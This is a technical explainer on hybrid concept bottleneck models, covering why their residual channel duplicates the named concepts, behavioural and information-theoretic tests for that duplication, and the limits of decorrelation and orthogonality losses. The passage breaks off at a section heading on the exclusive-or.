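# Keeping the residual of a hybrid concept bottleneck model from duplicating its concepts

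## What is a hybrid concept bottleneck model, and why does its residual repeat the concepts?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that predicts in two steps. It first estimates a set of concepts that people have named in advance, then computes the label from those estimates alone. A user can therefore look at the concepts behind a prediction, correct a wrong one, and see how the label changes. A hybrid CBM also gives the label predictor a residual, or side channel, which is a set of unnamed and unlabelled dimensions meant to supply whatever the concept list lacks. The residual usually raises accuracy, but it can also encode the named concepts. Correcting a concept then has less effect, or none, because the old value still reaches the label predictor through the residual.

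*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the design and gave its standard example. The input is an X-ray of a knee, and the label is the severity of osteoarthritis on a four-level scale. The network estimates ten concepts, which are clinical features such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the space between the bones. A small second network then computes the severity from those ten numbers. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact of the image, she can overwrite that value, and the second network recomputes the severity. In a network that predicts the concepts only as a side task, editing those outputs does not change the label, because the label is not computed from them.

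### How the model learns

Each training case consists of an input $x$, the true concepts $c$ and the true label $y$. Write $g$ for the part of the network that maps the input to concepts and $f$ for the label predictor, so that the prediction is $f(g(x))$. The concept loss compares each estimated concept with its true value, and the label loss compares the final prediction with $y$. Both are ordinary losses, typically squared error for graded quantities and cross-entropy for categories. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of minimising them:

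- Independent training fits $f$ to the true concepts and, separately, fits $g$ to estimate them. The two parts meet only at test time.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to the estimates that $g$ produces, errors included.
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimising

$$L_y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_c\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big).$$

In joint training, $\lambda$ is the weight on the concept loss. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with no concepts, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training.

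The bottleneck did not increase error on the knee X-rays. The sequential and joint models had a root-mean-square error of 0.418 on a grade that runs from 0 to 3, the independent model 0.435, and an ordinary network 0.441. On a second task, identifying bird species in photographs, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of images and the sequential and independent models about 24%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

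The order changes once someone corrects concepts. Correcting two of the ten knee features reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, which makes sense because its label predictor had learned from true concept values, and corrections supply those values. A joint model with a very small $\lambda$ did slightly worse after correction than before, because its concept dimensions no longer matched the real concepts. So even without a residual, a model's accuracy before correction does not reliably predict how it will respond to correction.

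A residual rules out independent and sequential training. Independent training needs true values for everything that $f$ receives, and sequential training needs a target for everything computed before $f$, but the residual's dimensions are unlabelled. Joint training remains possible. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) proposed an alternative called semi-independent training. The label predictor receives the true concepts together with the residual that the network computes from the input. The gradient of the label loss flows back through the residual only, so it cannot change the concept estimates.

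They made that restriction because, under joint training, the dimension meant to represent "bone spur" can pick up other facts that help predict the grade. Much of the literature calls this leakage, but it also uses the word for the reverse, in which the residual picks up information the concepts already carry. Only the second kind is the duplication that matters for hybrid models, and semi-independent training isolates it by preventing the first.

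### Complete and incomplete concept sets

A concept set is complete if the input provides no further information about the label once the concepts are known. Completeness depends on the label. For example, an animal's attributes may be enough to determine whether it is a reptile but not which species it is.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that concept sets are normally incomplete outside benchmarks. Labelling many concepts for every training case is expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. Some pipelines avoid the human labour by getting concepts from large pretrained models, but CBMs built this way still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, and he takes this as a sign that their concept sets are incomplete too.

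The experiments on hybrid CBMs keep returning to a handful of datasets, which differ mostly in how complete their concepts are.

- CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers marked 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and often disagreed. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species share. Each species then has one fixed profile, which makes the concept set complete by construction. Espinosa Zarlenga also uses an incomplete version with 22 of the 112.
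- Noisy CUB skips the vote and keeps the annotations of each single image. Zabounidis and colleagues class these concepts as incomplete and nearly unusable. Their CBM without a residual reached 47% accuracy on its own concept estimates and only 37% when the recorded annotations replaced them.
- CIFAR-100 is a set of images in 100 classes, which fall into 20 superclasses of five classes each. The superclass serves as the concept.
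- OAI (Osteoarthritis Initiative) is the source of the knee X-rays, 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients. Koh and colleagues started from 18 clinical features and dropped eight that were absent in at least 95% of the training data. Zabounidis and colleagues treat the remaining ten as complete.
- AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) comes with 85 attributes of animals. Espinosa Zarlenga keeps nine of them, picked at random, for a highly incomplete task.

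CIFAR-100 is the clearest example of how an incomplete concept set limits accuracy. Each superclass contains five classes, so a predictor given only the true superclass cannot exceed 20% accuracy. Zabounidis and colleagues trained a CBM on it that scored 11% with its own superclass estimates and 20% with the true ones. With a residual, the same kind of model scored 60% before any correction.

### Where the residual came from

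In their discussion of future work, Koh and colleagues had already suggested that a direct side channel from the input to the label could supplement an incomplete concept set. But this would prevent users from cleanly correcting a single concept, since the side channel might implicitly compute that concept too. They suggested regularizing the channel, or training it with an adversarial loss that stops it from using the existing concepts.

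In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used artificial data to test the simplest version, which adds a dimension with no regularizer. They drew three independent numbers per case and defined three concepts, each true if its number was positive. The label was true if at least two of the concepts were true. One model had labels for only two of the concepts and a single free dimension. They hoped joint training would make this dimension learn the third concept.

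The free dimension did not reliably capture the missing concept. Across runs, it predicted that concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and the two labelled concepts with AUCs of 0.5 ± 0.2 and 0.5 ± 0.3. AUC is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. An average near 0.5 can hide informative runs, however, because the free dimension has no preferred sign and an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1. The mean of 0.4 with such a wide spread is consistent with a dimension that captured the missing concept well in many runs, with its sign flipped in some of them. The spread for the labelled concepts likewise indicates duplication, and Mahinpei and colleagues report that the free dimension also carried those concepts in some runs. Because this is a toy experiment with one free dimension, it shows that duplication can happen but gives little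 evidence of how often it does.

Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, applied the idea to real photographs. They wanted the concept layer to be wider than the number of labelled concepts allows, and they compared the added dimensions to the tacit knowledge people use alongside the reasons they can state. Their loss adds two terms to the label loss and the concept loss. One keeps the model's weights on the concepts stable under small changes. The other trains a discriminator to tell whether a concept layer and a set of image features come from the same image, which favours a concept layer that holds a lot of information about the image. None of the four terms compares the unlabelled dimensions with the labelled ones. On CUB, the error fell from 19.9% for a plain CBM to 18.3% with 16 added dimensions and 17.7% with 144.

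The name for the side effect came later and still varies. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, call it concept-residual overlap.

### Correlation and mutual information

Most attempts to prevent duplication penalise some measure of how strongly the residual depends on the concepts. The simplest measure is correlation, the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well a straight line describes their relation. For example, suppose the concept $c$, "bone spur", is 1 in half of all knees and 0 in the rest, and a residual dimension $r$ is also 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, and matches $c$ in 90% of cases. Both are 1 in 45% of cases, so the covariance is $0.45 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.20$. Each variance is 0.25, so the correlation is 0.8. If the residual is instead 0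 whenever there is no spur and +1 or −1 with equal chance when there is one, its correlation with $c$ is exactly 0 because the positive and negative values cancel, but squaring it still recovers $c$ without error.

Mutual information closes this gap. For discrete variables it is

$$I(C;R) = \sum_{c,r} p(c,r)\,\log_2 \frac{p(c,r)}{p(c)\,p(r)},$$

the average number of bits by which learning $R$ reduces uncertainty about $C$. It is zero if and only if the two are independent, which is why Zabounidis and colleagues prefer it to correlation as a target. The residual that matches the concept 90% of the time shares 0.53 bits with it. The one that switches sign shares a full bit, the most that any variable can share with an evenly split yes-or-no concept. Correlation ranks the two in the wrong order. Mahinpei and colleagues met the same problem in a trained network, where they could still predict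 concepts from dimensions that a whitening layer had decorrelated.

The same quantity also defines completeness precisely. Espinosa Zarlenga writes the condition as $I(Y;X \mid C) \approx 0$, meaning that once the concepts are known, the input provides almost no more information about the label. For CIFAR-100, assume that all classes are equally common and that the image determines the class. Identifying one of 100 classes then takes 6.64 bits. The superclass supplies 4.32 bits, so the residual has to carry the other 2.32. Any information the residual also carries about the superclass is duplication.

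### Why duplication happens

The usual loss does not penalize the residual for copying a concept, because the concept loss depends only on the labelled dimensions and the label loss depends only on the final prediction. Zabounidis and colleagues note that nothing forces the label predictor to use the concepts instead of the residual.

Nothing forbids the residual from copying the concepts, and gradient descent tends to produce copies. Only the label loss trains an unregularized residual, and it pushes the residual towards whatever predicts the label. On CIFAR-100 the obvious candidate is the class itself. A residual that encodes the class in full holds all 6.64 bits, and since every class belongs to just one superclass, it repeats the superclass concept entirely. Encoding only the position of the class within its superclass would work just as well alongside the concept, but the label loss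 doesn't favour that option. Copying is also easy. In the networks of Zabounidis and colleagues, the concept layer and the residual branch off from the same image features at the last layer, so the residual has access to whatever the concept layer needs.

With a complete concept set, useful residuals have no alternative. If the true concepts already hold everything the input can tell about the label, then any label information in the residual is information that it shares with the concepts. The gain that Sawada and Nakamura found on CUB should be read in this light. Since those 112 concepts are complete, the added dimensions could not have supplied a missing concept. They could only help where the model had estimated the existing ones badly, in effect by a second reading of the same bird. (Part of the gain may have another source, since their model also lets the weights on the concepts vary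 with the image.)

When the residual copies a concept, correcting that concept has less effect on the label. Suppose that one concept $c$, either 0 or 1, decides the label, and that the correct logit is $4c - 2$. The logit is the score that the model turns into a probability, and the label is "yes" when it is above zero. If the residual holds $m$ exact copies of $c$, the label predictor has $m+1$ identical inputs, and any weights on them that add up to 4 fit the data perfectly. These weights receive identical gradients, so if they start out equal, they stay equal. Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights, also favors an even split because that makes the sum smallest. Each input therefore gets a weight of $4/(m+1)$.

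In a new case, the concept is truly 1, but the model estimates it as 0 and the copies are also 0. The logit is −2, so the model predicts "no" with 88% confidence. When a user corrects the concept to 1, the copies stay at 0, so the logit rises by only $4/(m+1)$.

| Copies in the residual | Weight on each input | Sum of squared weights | Logit after correction | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
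| 0 | 4 | 16 | +2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.27 |

With no copy in the residual, correcting the concept flips the label. With one copy, the model is exactly undecided, and with three it still answers "no" even though the user has supplied the right value of the only concept that matters. The third column shows that weight decay favors the copies. Without corrections, the three models give the same answer whenever the copies match the concept estimate, so task accuracy cannot distinguish them. Detecting duplication therefore requires tests that change the concepts or the residual.

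The example is a worst case in one respect, because it assumes that the copies share the concept's mistake. If three copies had held the correct value, the logit would have been +1 before any correction, and the duplication would have helped. But when both branches start from the same features, the copies are more likely to share the mistake than to avoid it.

Semi-independent training may not prevent this duplication, even though the label predictor learns from true concepts and should gain little from an imperfect copy. A large network can fit its training images closely, so the copy may look nearly exact on those images. Its errors then appear only on new images, after the weights are fixed.

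The results on the knee X-rays are consistent with this. Zabounidis and colleagues used semi-independent training there, and their CBM without a residual went from 69% to 96% accuracy when the ten true concept values replaced the estimates. With the same ten values, the hybrid with an unregularized residual improved only from 72% to 78%.

A weight of 4 on the concept and 0 on every copy would fit the training data as well as the even split does. With those weights, a correction works in full no matter how many copies the residual holds. Responsiveness thus depends on the label predictor as well as on the residual. Espinosa Zarlenga makes this point about hybrid CBMs in particular, which tend not to respond to corrections when they learn from the joint loss alone, even though they keep concepts and residual in separate dimensions. Decorrelation and mutual-information penalties aim to reduce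 the copying, while his own proposal, an added label loss computed on fully corrected concepts, aims to change the weights.

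## How can one tell that a residual repeats the concepts?

A residual can copy the concepts without the label predictor using the copy, so researchers measure copying and reliance on the copy in different ways. Behavioural tests change the concepts or the residual of a trained model and record the effect on the predicted label. Statistical measures estimate how much information the residual shares with the concepts, whether or not the label predictor uses it.

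### Three tests on a trained model

Zabounidis and colleagues proposed three behavioural tests in 2023. None of them requires retraining the model.

- Correct every concept. The tester replaces all concept estimates with the true values, leaves the residual alone and measures accuracy.
- The random-concept test. The tester replaces a case's concept estimates with those of another case picked at random, again leaving the residual alone. The new values come from a real case, so they form a plausible combination.
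- The random-residual test. The tester keeps the concept estimates and feeds the label predictor an arbitrary residual.

What a model without duplication should score depends on the concept set.

| Test | Complete set | Incomplete but useful set | Set too noisy to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct every concept | Same as a CBM without a residual | Above a CBM without a residual | Possibly lower than with duplication |
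| Random concepts | Near chance | A drop, sometimes to near chance | Almost no change |
| Random residual | No loss | Some loss | Near chance |

When the concept set is complete, the CBM without a residual is the standard for comparison. On the bird photographs of CUB, that model scores 99% with the true concepts and 2% with another bird's. Its score with the wrong concepts is also a better guide to what counts as "near chance" than the number of possible labels. The knee X-rays of OAI have four grades, which suggests 25%, but the CBM without a residual scores 39% with another patient's concepts, presumably because some grades are much more common than others.

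When the concept set is incomplete, CIFAR-100 is simple enough to calculate the expected accuracies by hand, since it has 20 superclasses of five classes each. Suppose the concepts give the superclass, and the residual encodes only the position of the class within it, without error. With the true superclass, the model can reach 100% accuracy, compared with 20% from the superclass alone. With another image's superclass, it is right only if the two images share one, which happens 5% of the time. With the true superclass and a random position, it is right 20% of the time.

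Zabounidis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what corrected accuracy a model without duplication should reach on most incomplete concept sets. The expected drop in the random-concept test also depends on how the label combines information from the concepts and the residual. If the residual supplies only a position within a superclass, it is useless without the superclass, so accuracy collapses. If the residual instead supplies independent evidence about the label, accuracy should fall only by what the concepts had contributed.

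When concepts are noisy, a small drop in accuracy under random concepts is ambiguous. The residual may duplicate the concepts, or the label predictor may sensibly ignore the noisy concepts and work from the residual. With an unregularized residual, the hybrid's accuracy fell from 76% to 74% under random concepts on the noisy version of CUB, and from 79% to 75% on the complete version. Zabounidis and colleagues interpret the first drop as reasonable neglect of bad concepts and the second as duplication.

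To tell the two situations apart, they train a CBM on the concepts alone and call the concepts unusable if its accuracy is close to chance. Noisy CUB does not meet this criterion, since the CBM reaches 47% accuracy there, far above the 0.5% expected by chance. The noisy annotations evidently carry a good deal of information about the species, so some of the insensitivity on noisy CUB may be duplication.

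### Why a gain from corrections is not enough

In the first test, a rise in accuracy when someone corrects the concepts shows that the label predictor uses them, but it does not show that the residual is free of copies.

In the earlier example, the residual holds three copies of the one concept that matters. The model gives the concept estimate and each copy a weight of 1, and answers "yes" when they add up to more than 2. Suppose that half of all cases are truly "yes". In 80% of cases the image is clear, and all four inputs have the correct value. In the other 20% the image is blurred, all four inputs are 0.5, and the model can only guess. Overall, it gets 90% of cases right.

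Correcting the concept makes the prediction right in every blurred case, because the copies contribute 1.5 and the corrected value brings the sum to either 2.5 or 1.5. Accuracy rises to 100%. If the tester instead swaps in a concept value from another case, the three copies outweigh it in every clear case, and predictions in the blurred cases are still no better than chance.

| Model | No change | Concept corrected | Concept from another case |
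|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| Three copies | 90% | 100% | 90% |

The first two columns are identical. Corrections helped the second model only where its residual did not favor any answer, and would have failed wherever the residual's copies of the concepts were confidently wrong.

The trained networks show the same pattern. On complete CUB, correcting all concepts raised the unregularized hybrid's accuracy from 79% to 93%, but the model also scored 75% with another bird's concepts. Two regularized hybrids, one with iterative normalization and one with a mutual-information penalty, both reached 96% after correction, but with random concepts the first scored 60% and the second 19%. Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that corrections alone cannot establish that a model is free of duplication, and that with a complete concept set, any accuracy well above chance under random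 concepts must come from the residual.

The random-residual test is useful because a label predictor can depend on both inputs at once, so that disturbing either one makes its predictions worse. On the knee X-rays, the same two methods scored 38% and 40% with random concepts, about as low as the CBM without a residual. With random residuals, however, the model with iterative normalization dropped from 71% to 56%, while the one with the mutual-information penalty dropped only from 67% to 66%.

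This last test can be misleading if the replacement residual is not a real one, since values can disrupt the label predictor's output simply because they never occurred in training.

 The random-concept test avoids this by borrowing from another case, and the same could be done for the residual.

### Measuring the shared information

Statistical measures compare the residual with the concepts directly, without using the label predictor. Zabounidis and colleagues used two, cross-correlation and mutual information. They computed cross-correlation as the covariance of each concept dimension with each residual dimension over a batch of cases. They estimated mutual information with CLUB, which fits a network to predict the residual from the concepts and then compares matched with mismatched pairs. They trained this estimator for five epochs on every finished model, including models that had been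 trained without it.

Neither measure has a known safe level. Zabounidis and colleagues tested whether the measures predict behaviour by regressing accuracy after full correction on each measure, separately for each dataset and residual size. The table gives r², the share of the variation in that accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for.

| Residual dimensions | CIFAR-100, correlation | CIFAR-100, mutual information | CUB, correlation | CUB, mutual information | OAI, correlation | OAI, mutual information |
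|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| 32 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 64 | – | – | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

They think mutual information predicts corrected accuracy well except in small residuals, and that correlation predicts it less well. The results on CIFAR-100 and OAI fit this. On CUB, however, correlation was the better predictor at five of the seven residual sizes, and with four dimensions it was far better, at 0.70 against 0.08 for mutual information.

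These figures are less reliable than their two decimal places imply. The experiments compared four kinds of hybrid over three random seeds, so a regression at one residual size probably rests on about twelve models. With twelve points, an r² below roughly 0.33 is not distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. The points also form clusters, one for each kind of hybrid. On CIFAR-100, the models with the mutual-information penalty reached 83% after correction, while the other three kinds reached between 68% and 73%. One separate cluster like this can produce a high r² by itself. Finally, the regressions use corrected accuracy as the outcome, which is the test that Zabounidis and colleagues found insufficient. Accuracy under random concepts would have been a more informative outcome.

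Comparing CLUB estimates may also be circular, because one of the four kinds of hybrid was trained to minimise one. If that hybrid then gets the lowest estimate, the result may show little more than that the optimisation worked. Fitting a new estimator after training partly solves this, because the hybrid cannot have adapted to the errors of an estimator that didn't exist during training. But the new estimator will still miss anything that all estimators of its form miss. Consider the earlier residual that switches sign at random when a concept is present and is 0 otherwise. An estimator that predicts only the residual's average, with a fixed spread around it, would predict 0 in both cases and report no shared information.

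This objection only partly applies to the regressions, because corrected accuracy does not involve CLUB. The random-concept results don't involve CLUB either, and they are better evidence that the penalty changes how a model behaves. A convincing test of the separate claim that the residual holds less information about the concepts would use a measure other than CLUB, such as a new classifier trained to recover each concept from the residual, as Mahinpei and colleagues did with whitened dimensions.

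Zabounidis and colleagues (2026) measure the overlap between residual and concepts separately from its consequences, namely how important the concepts are to the prediction and how effective corrections are. They apply these metrics to CIFAR-100, AwA2, CUB, OAI and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labelled facial attributes. Ordinary hybrid models showed significant overlap, and reducing it with a mutual-information penalty restored both reliance on the concepts and robustness under correction. This supports a link between overlap and behaviour more directly than the 2023 regressions do, because the experimenters set out to change the overlap and then observed the behaviour.

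### The Sidechannel Independence Score

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, approach the problem from the side of reliance. They run a hybrid model in two modes. In the default mode the label predictor receives the concepts and the residual as usual. In the bottleneck mode it receives the same concepts, but the residual no longer depends on the input. For a residual made of continuous numbers they substitute its average over the training set, or a fixed replacement learned in training. Write $\hat y(x)$ for the default prediction and $\bar y(x)$ for the bottleneck prediction. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the probability that they agree:

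$$\mathrm{SIS} = \Pr_{x}\big[\hat y(x) = \bar y(x)\big].$$

In practice, the score is the share of test cases in which the two predictions match. This resembles the random-residual test, but the comparison uses the model's default prediction instead of the true label. Computing the score therefore requires no labels, and a model that makes the same errors in both modes still scores high.

Because the estimate is a simple proportion, Hoeffding's inequality limits its error. For $n$ independent test cases,

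$$\Pr\big(|\widehat{\mathrm{SIS}} - \mathrm{SIS}| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Debot and Marra illustrate this with a measured score of 60% on 1,000 cases and give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. This interval does not follow from the formula. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40 / 2000} \approx 0.043$, so the interval should be about 55.7% to 64.3%. A margin of two points either way would require about 4,600 cases. The mistake does not affect the definition, but it matters when choosing the size of a test set.

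The score measures how much a model uses its residual. Whether that use amounts to duplication depends on the concept set, and a low score on an incomplete set is not evidence of duplication. In bottleneck mode, a CIFAR-100 model can predict at most one class per superclass. Any model with perfect default accuracy therefore scores 20% or less, whether its residual holds only the class's position within the superclass or the entire class.

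A low score indicates that the residual repeats the concepts if the concept set is complete and the label predictor is flexible enough to compute the label from the concepts. A linear label predictor cannot compute every function of the concepts, so it may need the residual to hold combinations of them. Debot and Marra tested a complete set using pairs of handwritten digits, where the concepts are the two digits and the label is their sum. Models trained only for accuracy still had low scores, even those with a neural network as label predictor. Their residuals influenced the label although the concepts already contained all the information needed.

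Debot and Marra also contrast their score with an earlier completeness score by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, which divides the information the concepts hold about the label by the information the concepts and the input together hold about it. If a linear label predictor puts zero weight on every concept and all its weight on one residual dimension that merely re-encodes a complete concept set, the completeness score is 1, the best possible, even though the prediction ignores the concept layer. Debot and Marra consider this a defect of the completeness score as a measure of interpretability. The two scores may work well together for detecting duplication, since one would expect high completeness and low independence when the residual repeats the concepts and the label predictor relies on the repetition.

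### Leakage scores for the concept units

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) mostly study leakage in the opposite direction, in which the concept units carry more than their concepts. They define a concepts-task score for excess information about the label and an interconcept score for excess information about other concepts, and they report that both strongly predict how a model behaves under correction. Neither score measures what a separate residual copies.

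The boundary between concepts and residual is less clear in concept embedding models. They represent each concept by a pair of vectors and mix the two according to the concept's estimated probability. Parisini and colleagues find substantial leakage in these models under every choice of hyperparameters, and Debot and Marra count the same vectors as a residual. Because the concept representation holds the extra information, a score for concept units measures at least part of what a residual would otherwise carry.

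Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, give an explicit formula. With $c$ for the true concepts, $\hat c$ for the model's concept units and $y$ for the label, leakage is

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the label. To estimate it they train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the concept units together. The difference between their average log losses is the estimate.

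The method was tested mainly on artificial data with a controlled amount of leakage, using 500 to 10,000 cases and 50 or 200 concepts. In nearly all configurations, the estimates fell as the true leakage fell, most reliably when the classifiers were boosted decision trees. A few estimates were negative, although leakage itself cannot be. This can happen when the leakage is small, because the errors in the two terms can then exceed it.

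With a residual $r$ in place of $\hat c$, this becomes $I(y;r \mid c)$, which measures what the residual adds about the label once the concepts are known. A hybrid model needs that contribution, so the quantity does not measure duplication. On CIFAR-100 it is 2.32 bits both for a residual that holds only the position within the superclass and for one that holds the entire class. Subtracting it from $I(y;r)$, the residual's total information about the label, separates the two, giving 0 bits for the first and 4.32 for the second. But the difference can mislead when the label depends on a combination of concepts and residual. If the label is "yes" exactly when a concept and an independent residual bit differ, the residual alone carries no information about the label and the difference is −1 bit, which could cancel real duplication elsewhere in the residual. The mutual information between residual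 and concepts, $I(c;r)$, has no such cancellation, though it is harder to estimate when both have many dimensions.

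## What do decorrelation and orthogonality losses remove, and what do they miss?

A decorrelation loss removes linear relations between single concepts and single residual dimensions. It takes little computation and can be added to any hybrid model. But the loss can be zero while the residual still determines every concept, because the relation may be nonlinear or may involve several concepts at once.

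### The cross-covariance penalty step by step

For a training batch of $b$ cases, let $C$ be a table with one row per case and one column per concept, and let $R$ be a table of the residual activations, with one row per case and one column per residual dimension.

1. Subtract from each column its average over the batch, which gives $\tilde C$ and $\tilde R$.
2. Divide each column by its standard deviation. This step is optional.
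3. Compute $S = \frac{1}{b}\tilde C^\top \tilde R$. Entry $S_{ij}$ is the covariance of concept $i$ with residual dimension $j$, or their correlation if step 2 was included.
4. Square every entry and add up the squares, so that positive and negative entries cannot cancel.
5. Multiply the sum by a weight $\lambda_\perp$ and add it to the label loss and the concept loss.

*When Covariance Is Not Enough* (Traeuble, de Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) uses this penalty in a generative model of single cells. It skips step 2 and divides by $b-1$ instead of $b$. The change in divisor makes no practical difference because the weight absorbs it.

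Skipping step 2 lets the network lower the penalty without removing any information. If the residual shrinks to a tenth of its size and the label predictor multiplies its weights on the residual by ten, the predictions stay the same and the penalty falls to a hundredth of its value. The network can also lower the penalty by making its concept estimates worse, if $C$ holds those estimates and the gradient reaches them. Using the true concept values or blocking the gradient through $C$ prevents this.

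In an example batch of four knees, concept 1 is joint narrowing on the inner side, concept 2 is joint narrowing on the outer side, and the residual has two dimensions.

| Knee | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Residual 1 | Residual 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every column has an average of ½, so centring turns each 1 into +½ and each 0 into −½. Concept 1 and residual 1 always have the same sign. Their four products are all ¼, and the covariance is ¼. For concept 1 and residual 2 the products are −¼, +¼, −¼ and +¼, which add up to zero. The two remaining pairs also give zero, so

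$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the penalty is 1/16 before weighting. With step 2, the entry ¼ becomes a correlation of 1, and so does the penalty.

All of it comes from residual 1, which is a copy of concept 1. Residual 2 is 1 exactly when the two concepts differ, so they determine it completely, but it adds nothing.

### The formula printed in 2023

Zabounidis and colleagues printed their decorrelation loss in 2023 as

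$$\mathrm{Cov}_{CR} = \frac{1}{b}C^\top R, \qquad L_{\text{decorr}} = \sum_{i \neq j} (\mathrm{Cov}_{CR})_{ij}^2 .$$

This formula has no centring, and it omits the entries with $i = j$. Omitting the diagonal makes sense for the covariance matrix of a single set of variables, where the diagonal holds the variances. But in a matrix of concepts against residual dimensions, the diagonal pairs each concept with the residual dimension that has the same number, and the numbering is arbitrary. Read literally, the loss doesn't penalise a residual dimension for copying the concept it is paired with.

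For the four knees, the printed formula gives a matrix with ½ in the top left corner and ¼ everywhere else. The loss counts only the two off-diagonal entries, which contribute 1/16 each, for a total of 1/8. These entries pair concept 1 with residual 2 and concept 2 with residual 1, and both pairs are statistically independent. The copy of concept 1 in residual 1 falls on the diagonal, so the loss does not penalize it.

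The problem would be worse on CIFAR-100. Suppose 20 columns of zeros and ones encode the superclass, and the first 20 residual dimensions repeat them exactly. No image belongs to two superclasses, so every off-diagonal product would be zero, and the loss would be zero even though the residual copied the whole concept set.

These may only be slips of notation, since the word "covariance" implies centring and the stated aim was to keep overlapping information out of the two layers. The results don't show which formula the experiments used. On CUB, the loss lowered accuracy under random concepts from 75% to 61%, so it evidently discouraged some copying. On CIFAR-100, that accuracy stayed at 59%, as expected from the literal formula, but iterative normalization has no such exemption and also left it at 59%. A reimplementation should centre the columns and sum over all pairs.

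### Orthogonal vectors are something else

Zabounidis and colleagues say they aim to make the two representations orthogonal. When the columns of $C$ and $R$ are centred, zero covariance does make each concept column orthogonal to each residual column, where each column is a vector with one coordinate per case. But papers also use the term "orthogonality loss" for conditions on quite different vectors.

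One example comes from concept bottleneck generative models, which Ismail and colleagues introduced in 2024. These models generate data from known concepts plus an unlabelled channel. As Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an added loss encourages the unknown embeddings to be orthogonal to the embeddings of the known concepts. (An embedding is a vector that represents a concept or a channel inside the network.)

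Penalising the squared inner product between each case's concept embedding and its residual does not prevent duplication. Suppose the concept embedding is (1, 0) if a knee has a bone spur and (−1, 0) if it does not, and the residual is (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the same two situations. The inner product is zero for every knee, so the loss is zero, yet the residual is a perfect copy of the concept. The loss can also penalise a residual that contains no information about the spur. If a coin toss decides whether the residual is (1, 0) or (−1, 0), the squared inner product is 1 for every knee.

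Other orthogonality losses separate the concepts from one another and do not involve a residual. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) works with concept activation vectors, each of which is a direction in a layer of a trained network that represents one concept. If the rows of $V$ are these vectors, scaled to unit length, the loss is $\|VV^\top - I\|_F^2$, the sum of squared differences between the matrix of their cosine similarities and the identity matrix. The paper cautions that a very large weight on this loss would probably produce random orthogonal directions that no longer point to their concepts. Even when training succeeds, the concepts' activations can still be correlated, just as height and weight are correlated across people even though a chart plots them on perpendicular axes.

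The concept orthogonal loss of Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, compares images with each other. Each image $i$ has a single feature vector $q_i$ in the last layer before the concept outputs. For every concept, the loss sorts the pairs of images in a batch by whether they have the same value of that concept. It adds up the cosine similarities of the matching pairs in $d_1$ and those of the differing pairs in $d_2$:

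$$L_{\text{COL}} = (1 - d_1) + \lambda\,|d_2| .$$

Training therefore pulls together the vectors of images that share a concept value and pushes the vectors of images that differ on it towards a right angle. These two effects often conflict because each image has only one vector for all its concepts. A pair of bird images that agree on 100 of 112 attributes is counted 100 times in $d_1$ and 12 times in $d_2$, so the loss mostly pulls their vectors together unless $\lambda$ is large.

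In their experiments, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.1% on CUB, from 96.6% to 97.0% on AwA2, and from 53.4% to 54.2% on a set of tumour images. The gain on the tumour images is no larger than the reported spread of 0.8 to 0.9 points. None of these figures are evidence about duplication, because the model's final label predictor receives only the concepts.

### The exclusive-or

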